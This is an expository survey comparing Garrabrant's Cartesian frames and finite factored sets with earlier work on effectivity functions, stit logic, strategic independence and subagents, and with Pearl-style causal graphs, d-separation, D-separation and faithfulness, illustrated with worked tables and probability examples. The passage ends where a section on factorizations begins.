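Ensuring has exact counterparts in earlier work. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced effectivity functions into social choice theory in 1982. An effectivity function lists, for each coalition of voters or players, the sets of outcomes it can force. In a game, a coalition is "α-effective" for a set of outcomes S if its members have a joint strategy that puts the outcome in S whatever everyone else does. If a frame's rows are the coalition's joint strategies and its columns are everyone else's, this is the definition of an ensurable event. Preventing S means being α-effective for its complement.

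In 2002, Marc Pauly turned effectivity functions into a modal logic called coalition logic. The formula [C]φ means that coalition C can make φ true at the next step, so C controls φ when [C]φ and [C]¬φ both hold. Pauly also gave a short list of conditions that determine, for finite sets of outcomes, which effectivity functions come from actual games. For example, if two coalitions share no members and one can force S while the other can force T, together they must be able to force both.

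Garrabrant's framework has no fixed list of players. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adds one by extending Cartesian frames to many agents, and it defines ensurable, preventable and controllable events for each agent. This brings the definitions closer to effectivity functions again.

Philosophers reached a similar idea through the logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, which Nuel Belnap and others developed from the late 1980s. Its models are trees of possible histories. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories still possible into groups, and the agent sees to it that S if S holds in every history in the chosen group. John Horty used this to analyse ability, so that an agent is able to bring about S if it is possible that the agent sees to it that S. This matches ensuring in a Cartesian frame with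 one row for each choice. Stit theorists also assume that any combination of simultaneous choices by different agents is possible, just as a Cartesian frame has an entry for every pair of row and column.

Control is stronger than deliberative stit, the closest notion in stit logic, in which an agent sees to it that S only if S was not already inevitable. In the meteor example, the agent can ensure the event "there is a meteor or the agent carries an umbrella" by always carrying an umbrella. The event isn't inevitable, so the agent can deliberatively see to it. But the agent doesn't control the event, because control requires being able to guarantee that it doesn't happen, and the meteor might strike.

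The 2021 paper on Cartesian frames by Garrabrant and colleagues does not define control or observation in its main text, but it does quote Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. An ensurable event fits that definition.

None of these accounts of forcing is enough to define observation. Suppose we swap the two entries in the "never carry" row of the four-row table, so that it reads nd, nr. Each row contains the same worlds as before, so the agent can ensure, prevent and control the same events. But the first column now contains both a rainy world, ur, and a dry one, nd, so rain is no longer observable. An effectivity function records which worlds a choice allows, but observation also depends on which entries in different rows share a column.

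Game theorists make a related distinction. An agent is "β-effective" for S if, for every column, it has some row that leads to S. The two-row umbrella agent is β-effective for matching the weather, since it has one option that works in rain and another that works in dry weather, but it isn't α-effective, because neither option works in both. The four-row agent is both. More generally, with finitely many columns, an agent that can observe exactly which column it is in can ensure everything for which it is β-effective. The converse fails, so equal α- and β-effectivity can't serve as the definition of full observation. For example, if either of two people can veto a plan, neither would gain any power over the result by knowing the other's vote in advance.

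Logicians who add knowledge to coalition logic or stit usually start with a relation that links situations an agent can't tell apart. They then consider only strategies that prescribe the same action in linked situations, so the agent's knowledge limits its options. Garrabrant's definition instead starts with the agent's options and derives something like knowledge from them.

### An older account of observation

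Strategic independence, a property of a game's payoff table, is a close counterpart of observability from economics. Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1993) identified it in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*. A set X of one player's strategies and a set Y of strategy combinations for the other players form a strategically independent pair if, for any two strategies r and s in X, some strategy t in X gives the same payoffs as r when the others play something in Y and the same payoffs as s when they don't. The economists called such a pair a normal form information set and used it to reason from the table about questions that had seemed to require the game tree, such as which threats are credible.

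This is the same idea as "act as r if S, and as s if not". If S is observable in a Cartesian frame and Y is the set of columns that lie inside S, then all the agent's options together with Y form a normal form information set, if we compare worlds instead of payoffs. Conversely, if all the agent's options and a set of columns Y form such an information set, and no world appears both in a column of Y and in a column outside Y, then the worlds in Y's columns make up an observable event.

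One difference between the definitions is that Swinkels and colleagues' set X can leave out some of the player's strategies, so it can represent what a player learns partway through the game. In the earlier example, the agent decides whether to go out before seeing the weather. Rain is not observable in the five-row frame, but the four rows for going out, paired with rain, form a normal form information set. For rain to be observable in a Cartesian frame, one would first have to restrict the agent to those four rows.

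The other difference is that a normal form information set concerns the other players' strategies, while an observable event is a set of worlds. A player's own choices can't be part of what the player learns about the others, so the economists' definition already separates control from observation. An event in a Cartesian frame can depend on both the agent and the environment, so Garrabrant needed a theorem to show that the agent can't observe what it controls.

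The economists also tried to recover the tree from the table, as Garrabrant later aimed to do with Cartesian frames. *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1994) considers every situation in which a player can decide as if knowing that the opponents had chosen from some subset of their strategies. A tree represents the table if the player really does know this in each of these situations. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a tree to exist, and an algorithm that constructs one whenever it does. Game theorists still use the concept, as in *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023). Garrabrant's introductory post doesn't cite this work.

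## Subagents and levels of description

Cartesian frames have no fixed list of players, so Garrabrant needed a way to tell from two tables alone whether one agent is part of another. The 2020 post *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* defines a relation meant to cover two cases. A football player is a subagent of the team, and someone who has promised not to do something is a subagent of the person they were before the promise. Garrabrant claims these are best understood as special cases of one concept, partly because one simple definition covers both.

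### Two definitions of a subagent

Let ⊥ be the frame with one row for each world and a single column, so that its agent picks the world. A frame C is a **subagent** of a frame D, written C ◁ D, if every morphism C → ⊥ factors through D, meaning that it is the composite of a morphism C → D and a morphism D → ⊥.

A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to ⊥ corresponds to a column of C. Its backward function sends the one column of ⊥ to some column e of C, so by the morphism equation, its forward function sends each row a to the world a · e. If D = (B, Z, ⋆), the definition therefore says that for every column e of C there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column z of D with h(z) = e.

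Suppose Ann and Ben run a market stall. Ann chooses whether to sell tea or ice cream, Ben chooses whether to set up in the park or at the station, and the weather is cold or hot. The entries are the day's takings. The team's table is:

| | Cold | Hot |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, park | 4 | 1 |
| Tea, station | 6 | 3 |
| Ice cream, park | 0 | 9 |
| Ice cream, station | 2 | 5 |

In Ann's own table, Ben's choice is part of the environment:

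| | Park, cold | Park, hot | Station, cold | Station, hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

A morphism from Ann's table to the team's must send her tea row to a row whose entries all appear in her tea row, so it must go to "tea, park" or "tea, station". Likewise, her ice cream row must go to one of the two ice cream rows. Ben must be in the same place in both chosen rows. If the tea row went to "tea, park" and the ice cream row to "ice cream, station", the cold column would have 4 and 2 in those rows, and Ann's table has no such column. This leaves exactly two morphisms, one for each of Ben's options. The park morphism reaches Ann's two park columns and the station morphism reaches the other two, so Ann is a subagent of the team.

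Different columns may therefore need different morphisms. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the condition as equivalent to having one morphism whose backward function reaches every column of C. This requirement is too strong, because the team has only two columns, so a single backward function can reach at most two of Ann's four.

The second definition starts with the larger agent and splits it. C is a subagent of D if there is a frame M = (X, Y, ⋄), whose entries are rows of D, such that C is the same, apart from duplicate rows and columns, as the frame with rows X, columns Y × Z and entries

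x • (y, z) = (x ⋄ y) ⋆ z.

M is a game that decides what D's agent does. For the stall, M is:

| | Ben: park | Ben: station |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: tea | tea, park | tea, station |
| Ann: ice cream | ice cream, park | ice cream, station |

Looking up each of these entries in the team's table, once for cold weather and once for hot, produces Ann's table.

To derive the second definition from the first in general, let the columns of M be all the morphisms from C to D, and let the entry for row a and morphism (g, h) be g(a). For the stall, this construction recovers Ben's two options. The combined frame has entries g(a) ⋆ z = a · h(z), so each of its columns is a column of C. The first definition implies that every column of C appears, so the combined frame differs from C only in duplicate columns.

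Conversely, each column y of M gives a morphism from the combined frame to D. Its forward function sends row x to x ⋄ y, and its backward function sends column z to (y, z). Together the backward functions reach every column of the combined frame, so the combined frame is a subagent of D. Adding or merging duplicates doesn't affect whether one frame is a subagent of another, so C is also a subagent of D.

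If C has at least one column, C ◁ D implies that there is a morphism from C to D, so D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. Ann can guarantee takings of at least 1 by selling tea, Ben can guarantee at least 2 by going to the station, and the team can guarantee at least 3 by doing both.

### Commitments and team members

C is an **additive subagent** of D if there is a suitable M with only one column. Each row of C then corresponds to a fixed row of D, so, apart from duplicates, C is D with some rows deleted and the environment unchanged. For example, the driver who can take the seaside road or the highway is an additive subagent of the driver who can also take the country road. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the smaller table as the result of committing not to take the country road.

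C is a **multiplicative subagent** of D if there is a suitable M in which every row of D appears. In this case one function,

f : X × Y × Z → W,

describes both frames. Apart from duplicates, C has rows X and columns Y × Z, D has rows X × Y and columns Z, and the entries of both are f(x, y, z). For the stall, X is Ann's choice, Y is Ben's and Z is the weather, so f(tea, station, hot) = 3. In the team's table this number is in the row "tea, station" and the column "hot". In Ann's table it is in the row "tea" and the column "station, hot". Ben has moved from the agent's side to the environment's, and nothing else has changed.

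The function treats X and Z alike, so the multiplicative relation also holds from the environment's side. If we transpose both tables, the weather becomes a multiplicative subagent of the team of Ben and the weather, which is Ann's environment. In general, C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when C is a subagent of D and the dual of D is a subagent of the dual of C.

By the **decomposition theorem**, C is a subagent of D if and only if there is a frame C′ such that C is a multiplicative subagent of C′ and C′ is an additive subagent of D.

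For the proof, suppose C is a subagent of D and take the frame M from the second definition. Let C′ be D without the rows that do not appear in M. Deleting rows gives an additive subagent, so C′ is an additive subagent of D. Every row of C′ appears in M, so the same M makes C a multiplicative subagent of C′. The converse holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and the subagent relation is transitive.

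Suppose Ann and Ben could also rent out the stall for 8, whatever the weather. Ann's table still describes a subagent of this five-option team, since the same two morphisms work. But she isn't a multiplicative subagent, because a multiplicative subagent's table contains the same worlds as its team's table, and Ann's has no 8. She isn't an additive subagent either, because her four different columns can't all come from the team's two weather columns. The frame C′ is the original four-row table, so Ann belongs to a team that has committed to running the stall instead of renting it out.

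The theorem supports the view that there is one concept here, because it shows that the general definition covers only team membership, commitment and their combination. It does not explain why team membership and commitment should go together. Someone could accept the theorem and still keep two separate words because they find it odd to say that a person who has made a promise is part of their earlier self.

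The relation also behaves less like "part of" than its name suggests. In Garrabrant's example, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide:

| | Bob prefers cake | Bob prefers pie |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie | pie |
| Let Bob decide | cake | pie |

As a team, Alice and Bob have two rows, cake and pie, and a single column, because nothing outside the team matters. Alice is a subagent of this team. But if she commits to not asking Bob, the third row of her table disappears and the two columns become duplicates. Merging them gives the team's table, so the team is an additive subagent of Alice. The two frames are subagents of each other but are not biextensionally equivalent.

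There are also degenerate cases. Every frame is a subagent of ⊥, and a frame with a row but no columns is a subagent of every frame, because the first has no columns to check.

### Four operations on frames

Garrabrant and colleagues define four operations for building related frames from a given one. Two of these are **committing**, which deletes some of the agent's rows, and **assuming**, which deletes some of the environment's columns. Committing always produces an additive subagent.

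Assuming something about the environment generally produces neither a subagent nor a larger agent that has the original as a subagent. If the driver assumes that it will be sunny, only the column with 7 and 5 remains. There is a morphism from the old table to the new one, but it can't reach the rainy column, which contains a 1. The subagent relation instead holds between the duals, where deleting a column becomes deleting a row.

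Any morphism (g, h) from C to D amounts to an assumption followed by a gain in options. The intermediate frame has the rows of C, the columns of D and the entries g(a) ⋆ z = a · h(z). Apart from duplicates, this frame is C with some columns deleted (the assumption), and D is this frame with some rows added (the gain in options).

**Externalizing** hands part of the agent's choice to the environment. Let P be a partition of the rows A, and let A/P be the set of functions q that pick one row from each part. The new frame has rows A/P, columns P × E and entries q(p) · e. The environment now chooses the part, and the agent chooses what to do within each part. If we divide the stall's four rows according to Ben's location, the result is:

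| | Park, cold | Park, hot | Station, cold | Station, hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tea | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Always ice cream | 0 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Tea in the park, ice cream at the station | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ice cream in the park, tea at the station | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

This table has two more rows than Ann's. It describes an Ann who finds out where Ben is before she decides what to sell, so she can observe his location in the sense of the previous section. A companion operation lets the agent choose the part and the environment choose q. The resulting table describes a Ben who chooses a location while Ann's plan for responding is part of his environment. Both operations produce multiplicative subagents of the team.

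**Internalizing** divides the columns into parts and gives the agent the choice of part. Garrabrant and colleagues call it the inverse of externalizing, but it doesn't always restore the original frame. If we internalize Ben's location in the table above, we recover the four combinations of product and place, but with four columns instead of two, because the environment now chooses the weather separately for each place. For example, it might be cold in the park and hot at the station.

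### Coarse and fine worlds

The frames compared so far all use the same set of worlds. A less detailed description lumps some worlds together, which we can express as a function p from a fine set W to a coarse set V. Replacing each entry w with p(w) turns a frame over W into a frame over V. Morphisms carry over unchanged, since equal entries remain equal.

In an example from the 2021 paper, an agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't, and what it gets depends on what is available:

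| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

The agent values either fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3. Replacing the snacks with these values turns the columns into (2, 2), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 2). The two columns without chocolate are now duplicates, and so are the two with chocolate, so the table collapses to:

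| | Only fruit | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

The distinction between apples and oranges has disappeared from the environment because it makes no difference to anything the coarse worlds record.

Coarsening doesn't affect whether an agent can ensure an event that both descriptions can express, but it can make an event observable. Suppose the umbrella agent has to check a forecast to follow either of its conditional policies, and the worlds record whether it checked. To observe rain, it would need an option that matches "always carry" in the rain and "never carry" otherwise, without any check, and the table has no such row. If we erase the record of checking, we get back the earlier four-row table, in which rain is observable.

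Going from coarse to fine is harder, because one coarse world can correspond to several fine worlds. Garrabrant lets the environment fill in the missing detail. In the snack example, the environment determines whether 2 means an apple or an orange, while 3 always means chocolate. Applying this to the small table gives exactly the four columns of the original.

The recovery works only because every combination of fruit and chocolate was possible in the original table. If chocolate were available only with oranges, the original table would have three columns but still collapse to the same small table. Refining that table would then add the impossible combination of apples and chocolate.

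The second definition of a subagent uses this same construction, and so connects the parts of an agent with levels of description. From Ann's point of view, what the team does is a coarse world, and M describes how she and Ben bring it about. The team's table then refines each coarse world into actual takings, which also depend on the weather.

### How much of this is new

Most of the ingredients are standard. The object ⊥ is one of the basic objects in the linear logic of Chu spaces, and category theorists routinely factor one morphism through another object. Game theorists routinely delete strategies or regroup players into a coalition and its opponents. Applying a function to each entry is an obvious operation on any matrix.

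The way these ingredients are combined into a subagent relation is more likely to be new. Category theory already has a notion of part, the subobject, and a category theorist compared it with Garrabrant's relation in a comment on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*. For Chu spaces, a subobject C of D corresponds to a morphism from C to D whose forward function sends different rows to different rows and whose backward function reaches every column of C. Any such morphism makes C a subagent of D, but the subobject notion is stricter than Garrabrant's. It covers the driver's commitment but not Ann's place in the team, because it requires a single backward function to reach all her columns.

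Garrabrant's definition is therefore not equivalent to the standard one. It is unclear whether anyone had studied the same relation on Chu spaces before 2020. Garrabrant and colleagues call subagency a novel contribution, but their paper does not compare it with earlier work on relations between Chu spaces.

The decomposition theorem follows from the definition in a few lines, so it is useful mainly for showing that the definition is coherent. The framework adds to the theory of coalitions a way to compare agents without first naming the players. For example, the morphisms from Ann's table to the team's revealed Ben's two options, even though neither table labeled which choices were his.

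### The philosophical programme

In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild proposed several philosophical uses for the framework, including applying it to Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds. People make decisions using simplified descriptions of their situation, and it is unclear what guarantees that the best act in a simple description would still be best in a more detailed one. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, argues that the small-worlds problem is no reason to prefer Conviction Narrative Theory to probabilistic accounts of decision-making, because Conviction Narrative Theory faces it too.

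The paper provides maps between descriptions but no conditions under which the best act stays the same. This problem doesn't arise in the snack example because both fruits are worth exactly 2. Usually a coarse outcome covers fine outcomes of different value, so its value is an average that depends on how likely each of them is. The framework has no probabilities, so, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, one can't even state in it that an agent maximizes expected utility. They leave adding probabilities to future work.

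Probabilities would be easy to add to a single table, but they would also have to fit the subagent relation. The team needs only a probability for hot weather, while Ann also needs one for Ben going to the station, which the team's table doesn't supply. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* later introduced "manageable" events, which an agent can bring about with at least a given probability if the other agents behave in particular ways. This adds a threshold to ensuring but doesn't relate a team's probabilities to those of its members.

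The paper goes furthest with commitment over time, since it defines the agent after a commitment as an additive subagent of the agent before it. Even this interpretation goes beyond the mathematics, because a precommitment is formally just the deletion of rows, which Garrabrant acknowledges could represent many other things. Deleting rows also never lets an agent ensure anything new. The relation therefore captures what an agent gives up by committing, but not the usual reason for committing, which is to influence what someone else does.

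The third proposal concerns the "independence thesis" that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Philosophers have tested this by asking whether ways of learning that succeed in isolation also succeed in groups, and they have counted a group as rational if all its members succeed. In a Cartesian frame, the group has options of its own, so one can judge it by the same standard as its members. Social choice theory, by contrast, combines the members' preferences over a fixed set of alternatives.

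The paper contains no result about the thesis, but a simple case shows how the comparison could work without probabilities. Suppose Ann can work on a joint order, which earns 3 if Ben helps and 0 if he doesn't, or serve customers alone, which earns 1 either way. If each chooses the option with the best worst case, Ben offers to help and Ann serves customers, so they earn 1. The team could guarantee 3 by choosing both actions together, so by this standard it is irrational even though both members are rational.

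The framework does not determine when a group should be treated as an agent. Ann and Ben have a joint table whether they cooperate, ignore each other or have never met. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) addresses this question using causal models of games. It counts a group as a collective agent if treating the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does.

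One of their examples is an actor-critic system in machine learning, in which an actor chooses actions to get high scores from a critic, and the critic tries to predict the true reward. Neither part aims at the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does. A table of options can't show this because it lists only what the pair could do, not what they will do.

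## Causal graphs and variables that determine one another

Cartesian frames contain no probabilities, but Garrabrant designed finite factored sets to draw conclusions from statistical data. They are easiest to understand as a response to particular difficulties in Pearl's theory of causal inference.

### Reading independences from a graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The arrows never form a cycle. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows. Geiger and Pearl (1988), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, give the example of rain that wets the pavement, which makes John slip. The graph is rain → pavement → slip. It has no arrow from rain to slip because rain makes John slip only by wetting the pavement.

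A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

The Uᵢ are background variables, which stand for everything the graph leaves out and are independent of each other. Whether John slips, for example, could be a function of whether the pavement is wet and a background variable for the grip of his shoes. Since the background variables are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one term per variable:

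P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This is the **Markov condition**. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. These independences imply others, and **d-separation** is a rule for finding all of them. It depends on three patterns of arrows.

The graph of rain, pavement and slip is a chain. Rain and slipping are dependent, but they become independent once we know the state of the pavement.

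In a fork, one variable influences two others. *An Introduction to Causal Modelling* (Baishya and Srinivasan, 2025) describes a heart transplant trial in which critically ill patients are more likely to get a transplant and also more likely to die. Overall, 7 of 13 patients with a transplant die, compared with 3 of 7 without one. But two thirds of the critically ill patients and a quarter of the others die, whether or not they get a transplant. Transplants and deaths are therefore dependent overall but independent given the severity of the illness.

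In a collider, two variables influence a third, as when either rain or a broken pipe can wet the pavement. Here conditioning on the third variable has the opposite effect. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and, independently, the pipe is broken on 10%. If either happens, the pavement gets wet with probability 0.9, and otherwise it stays dry. Seeing a wet pavement raises the probability of a broken pipe from 10% to 27%. Learning that it has also rained brings the probability back down to 10%, because the rain explains the wet pavement.

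In larger graphs, a path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains the middle node of a chain or fork on the path. It also blocks a path that has a collider if the set contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. Descendants matter because learning that John slipped is evidence that the pavement is wet. A set of variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

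*Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) summarizes the main theorems about d-separation. If Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution. So no rule that uses only the graph can find more independences.

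### Inferring arrows from data

Causal discovery reverses this process by inferring the graph from data. It usually relies on **faithfulness**, the assumption that every independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. A graph that satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness is a perfect map of the distribution, because its d-separations are exactly the distribution's independences.

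Suppose that in the data, rain and broken pipes are independent, but dependent given the state of the pavement. Each is also dependent on the pavement, whether or not we know the other. Rain and pipe then have no arrow between them, and each has an arrow to or from the pavement. There are four ways to direct these two arrows. Two are chains and one is a fork, and in all three, rain and pipe would be dependent, but independent given the pavement. Only the fourth, a collider with both arrows pointing to the pavement, matches the data. We can therefore infer from the data that rain influences the pavement and not the reverse, without an experiment or a record of what happened when.

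This argument assumes that the data include all common causes of the variables. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) lists a hidden common cause and selection in how the data were collected as alternatives to direct influence when explaining a correlation. Selection could make obesity and mortality negatively correlated among hospital patients, because an underweight patient may have a serious disease.

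With only two variables, independences can't determine the direction of an arrow. The graph X → Y corresponds to the product P(x) · P(y | x) and Y → X to P(y) · P(x | y). Any joint distribution can be written in both ways, so neither graph implies that X and Y are independent. Graphs with the same d-separations are **Markov equivalent**. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unlinked parents. The two chains and the fork above are therefore equivalent to each other but not to the collider.

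The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes the output of causal discovery under faithfulness as an equivalence class of graphs. Narrowing the class requires experiments or further assumptions, such as that each effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

Faithfulness can fail by coincidence. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) uses a model with three variables, in which X₁ influences X₃ both directly and through X₂:

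X₂ = a·X₁ + noise, X₃ = b·X₁ + c·X₂ + noise

The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is b + a·c. If a = c = 1 and b = −1, the two influences cancel and X₁ and X₃ are independent, although the graph has an arrow between them. Any small change to one coefficient makes them dependent again. Exact cancellation is therefore unlikely, but with limited data a near-cancellation can look exact. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) notes that such empirical violations of faithfulness can be quite common.

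### A list, its average and a noisy measurement

Garrabrant complained that someone has to supply this method with a list of variables, and that it breaks down when some variables are functions of others. He limited the complaint about functions to Pearl's theory as presented in the early chapters of *Causality*, and to cases without experimental data.

The standard example, described earlier, comes from the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues. X is a list of numbers, Y is their average, and Z is Y plus independent noise. In a small version, X is the results of two coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, so Y is 0, ½ or 1. Z could be a reading of Y from an inaccurate instrument.

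- X and Z are independent given Y, as already noted.
- Y and Z are independent given X. The list already fixes the average, so the reading can't add any information about it.
- Z depends on X and on Y.

The natural graph, X → Y → Z, captures the independence of X and Z given Y, because Y d-separates X from Z. It does not capture the independence of Y and Z given X, because conditioning on X cannot block the direct arrow from Y to Z. The graph Y ← X → Z captures the second independence but not the first.

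Other graphs do no better, because d-separation obeys the **intersection axiom**. Here, the axiom implies that if Y d-separates Z from X, and X d-separates Z from Y, then no unblocked path connects Z to X or Y.

To see why, suppose that with nothing known there is an unblocked path from Z to X or Y. The part of the path from Z to the first of the two it reaches, say X, has no colliders, since a collider would block it, so it can be blocked only by knowing a node on it. Y is not on this part, so it stays open when we know Y, and Y does not d-separate Z from X. If the path reaches Y first, the same argument shows that X does not d-separate Z from Y. A graph with both d-separations must therefore make Z independent of X and Y, which is false.

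Probabilistic independence obeys the intersection axiom if every combination of values has positive probability, as Pearl and colleagues stated in 1989. A variable that is a function of another violates this condition. For example, if one variable is the average of two coin flips, the combination of two heads and an average of 0 has probability zero.

This failure can make a discovery algorithm return a wrong graph. The PC algorithm, one of the standard methods, starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if the pair is independent given some of the other variables. Here it deletes the link between Y and Z because they are independent given X, and the link between X and Z because they are independent given Y. In the resulting graph nothing is connected to Z, although Z is a measurement of Y.

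The same independences hold if the coins are biased or the noise has a different distribution. They are therefore not a coincidence, unlike the cancelling coefficients, so assuming that coincidences are rare doesn't help.

### D-separation

Pearl's group recognized part of this problem early. In *Causal Networks*, Verma and Pearl (1988) observed that graphs with deterministic nodes contain more information than d-separation can extract. They described an extension, first called ID-separation and later D-separation, with a capital D. Geiger, Verma and Pearl treated it fully in 1990.

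D-separation applies to graphs in which some nodes are marked as functions of their parents. It keeps the existing conditions for blocking a path, but known variables also block a path if together they determine any node on it, including either end. Suppose we mark Y as a function of X in the graph X → Y → Z. X then determines Y, so knowing X blocks the path from Y to Z, and Y and Z are independent given X. Knowing Y blocks the path from X to Z as before, and the whole path is open when nothing is known. The graph now matches all three facts about the list, the average and the measurement.

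Garrabrant and colleagues write that even D-separation does not cover this example. Under the definition that Pearl and colleagues published in 1989, it does.

D-separation has a different limitation. It uses the fact that a node is a function of its parents, but not which function it is. Suppose the total on a restaurant bill is the price plus a tip that doesn't depend on the price, and the waiter's mood depends on the tip and some noise. The graph is price → total ← tip → mood, with the total marked as a function of price and tip. The price and the total determine the tip, so tip and mood are independent given price and total. D-separation doesn't detect this independence because it only follows functions from parents to children.

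It can't be faulted for missing this, because its completeness theorem concerns independences that hold for every choice of function. For some functions of price and tip, such as the total rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, we could not work out the tip from the price and the function's value. We could redraw the graph so that the tip is a function of price and total, but the graph would then have an arrow between price and tip, and would no longer imply that they are independent.

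*Error AMP Chain Graphs* (2013), which concerns graphs with both directed and undirected links, uses a broader definition, under which a node counts as determined if it is any function of the known variables. The tip would count under this definition. Applying it requires knowing more about the functions than the arrows show. This is a serious difficulty for Garrabrant's purposes, because he wanted to include every variable definable on a set of outcomes, and each of these is a specific function.

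### D-separation in recent work

Researchers still use D-separation, mostly for systems of equations and for questions about causal effects. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, builds on it to analyse a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. When the water level is steady, three equations hold:

- outflow = inflow
- outflow = drain area · √pressure
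- pressure = gravity · depth

Inflow determines outflow, and outflow and drain area together determine pressure. If the drain area varies at random, inflow, outflow and pressure have the same pattern of independences as the list, the average and the measurement. Mooij's graphs have nodes for equations as well as variables, and his separation rule combines D-separation with a way to handle feedback. The rule correctly implies that outflow and pressure are independent given inflow.

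The bathtub also shows why a graph of variables alone may not be enough to represent experiments. One could fix the depth by cutting the tub so that it overflows at a certain height, or by sealing it and keeping it full. The outflow through the drain depends on the depth and the drain area in the overflowing tub, but still equals the inflow in the sealed one. An ordinary structural causal model has only one way to set the depth, so it can't represent both experiments.

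Blom, Bongers and Mooij introduced causal constraints models, which are more general still. The constraints in these models don't have to assign each variable its own equation. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the models work with a fixed list of variables and have no counterpart to d-separation. Mooij partly addresses this with a special case that does have a separation rule. He also proves that D-separation given some known variables is the same as ordinary d-separation given those variables and everything they determine. The many existing results about d-separation can therefore be used for graphs with deterministic nodes.

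Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, show that it can help to know that a variable is a function of its parents, even if the function itself is unknown. For example, one may know that the legal driving age depends only on the country without knowing the age in each country. Knowing about such deterministic relationships sometimes lets one calculate a causal effect that the graph and data would otherwise leave undetermined, or do so without measuring some of the variables. They assume the graph is given in advance.

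*Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) replaces the graph with a hypergraph, in which a single link can connect several variables. This structure can encode arbitrary functional dependencies and allows cycles.

### Changing the variables

Two other lines of research deal with the choice of variables. Causal abstraction represents each level of description by its own causal model and studies the maps between models. For a gas, one model might contain the energy of every particle and another only the temperature. In the coin example, the detailed model would be X → Z and the coarse model Y → Z, with a map that replaces each list by its average. Each graph is faithful to its own pair of variables, but neither can express the independence of X and Z given Y, because it involves both levels. Factored spaces put both levels in one model by treating the list, the average and the measurement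 as functions on a single product of independent coordinates.

In practice, separating the levels is often sensible. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) considers groups of measurements, such as climate data from neighbouring points on a grid. Measurements from neighbouring points can almost determine each other, which violates faithfulness within a group, but faithfulness may still hold between groups if each group counts as a single variable.

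Causal representation learning tries to find the causal variables in raw data, and some research in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by acting and receiving rewards, has a similar aim. Many reinforcement learning algorithms save effort by using a division of the situation into variables, but someone has to provide that division. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) instead learns from images a set of variables that can be controlled independently of each other. Evidence about what can be controlled comes from intervention, which Garrabrant's version of the problem excludes.

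### How fair the complaints are

The complaint that variables must be supplied in advance is accurate for Pearl's method but much less so for the whole field, since finding the variables is now a research area itself. Relying on a given list is also often reasonable. A researcher who studies rain, pipes and pavements has good reason to choose those variables, and discarding that knowledge makes inference harder. The complaint is strongest when nobody knows the right variables and experiments are impossible.

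Whether the complaint about functions is fair depends on the task. Three decades before factored sets, Pearl and his colleagues had a good partial answer for reading independences from a known graph. Their framework also allowed for determinism, because every variable in a structural causal model is a function of its parents and its background variable. Problems for d-separation arise when a variable has no background variable of its own, as with the average.

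The complaint is still largely fair when it comes to discovering the graph from observational data. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes faithfulness as the usual assumption behind two main families of discovery methods, those that test for independence and the traditional ones that score candidate graphs. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of how well time-series discovery methods perform when their assumptions fail, includes five degrees of cancellation between paths but leaves deterministic relationships to future work. Mooij also lists learning the structure of his models from data as future work.

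## Finite factored sets: history, orthogonality and time

Garrabrant's replacement for the causal graph starts with a set of possibilities rather than a list of variables. It replaces the graph's arrows with a way of writing that set as a product.

### Factorizations

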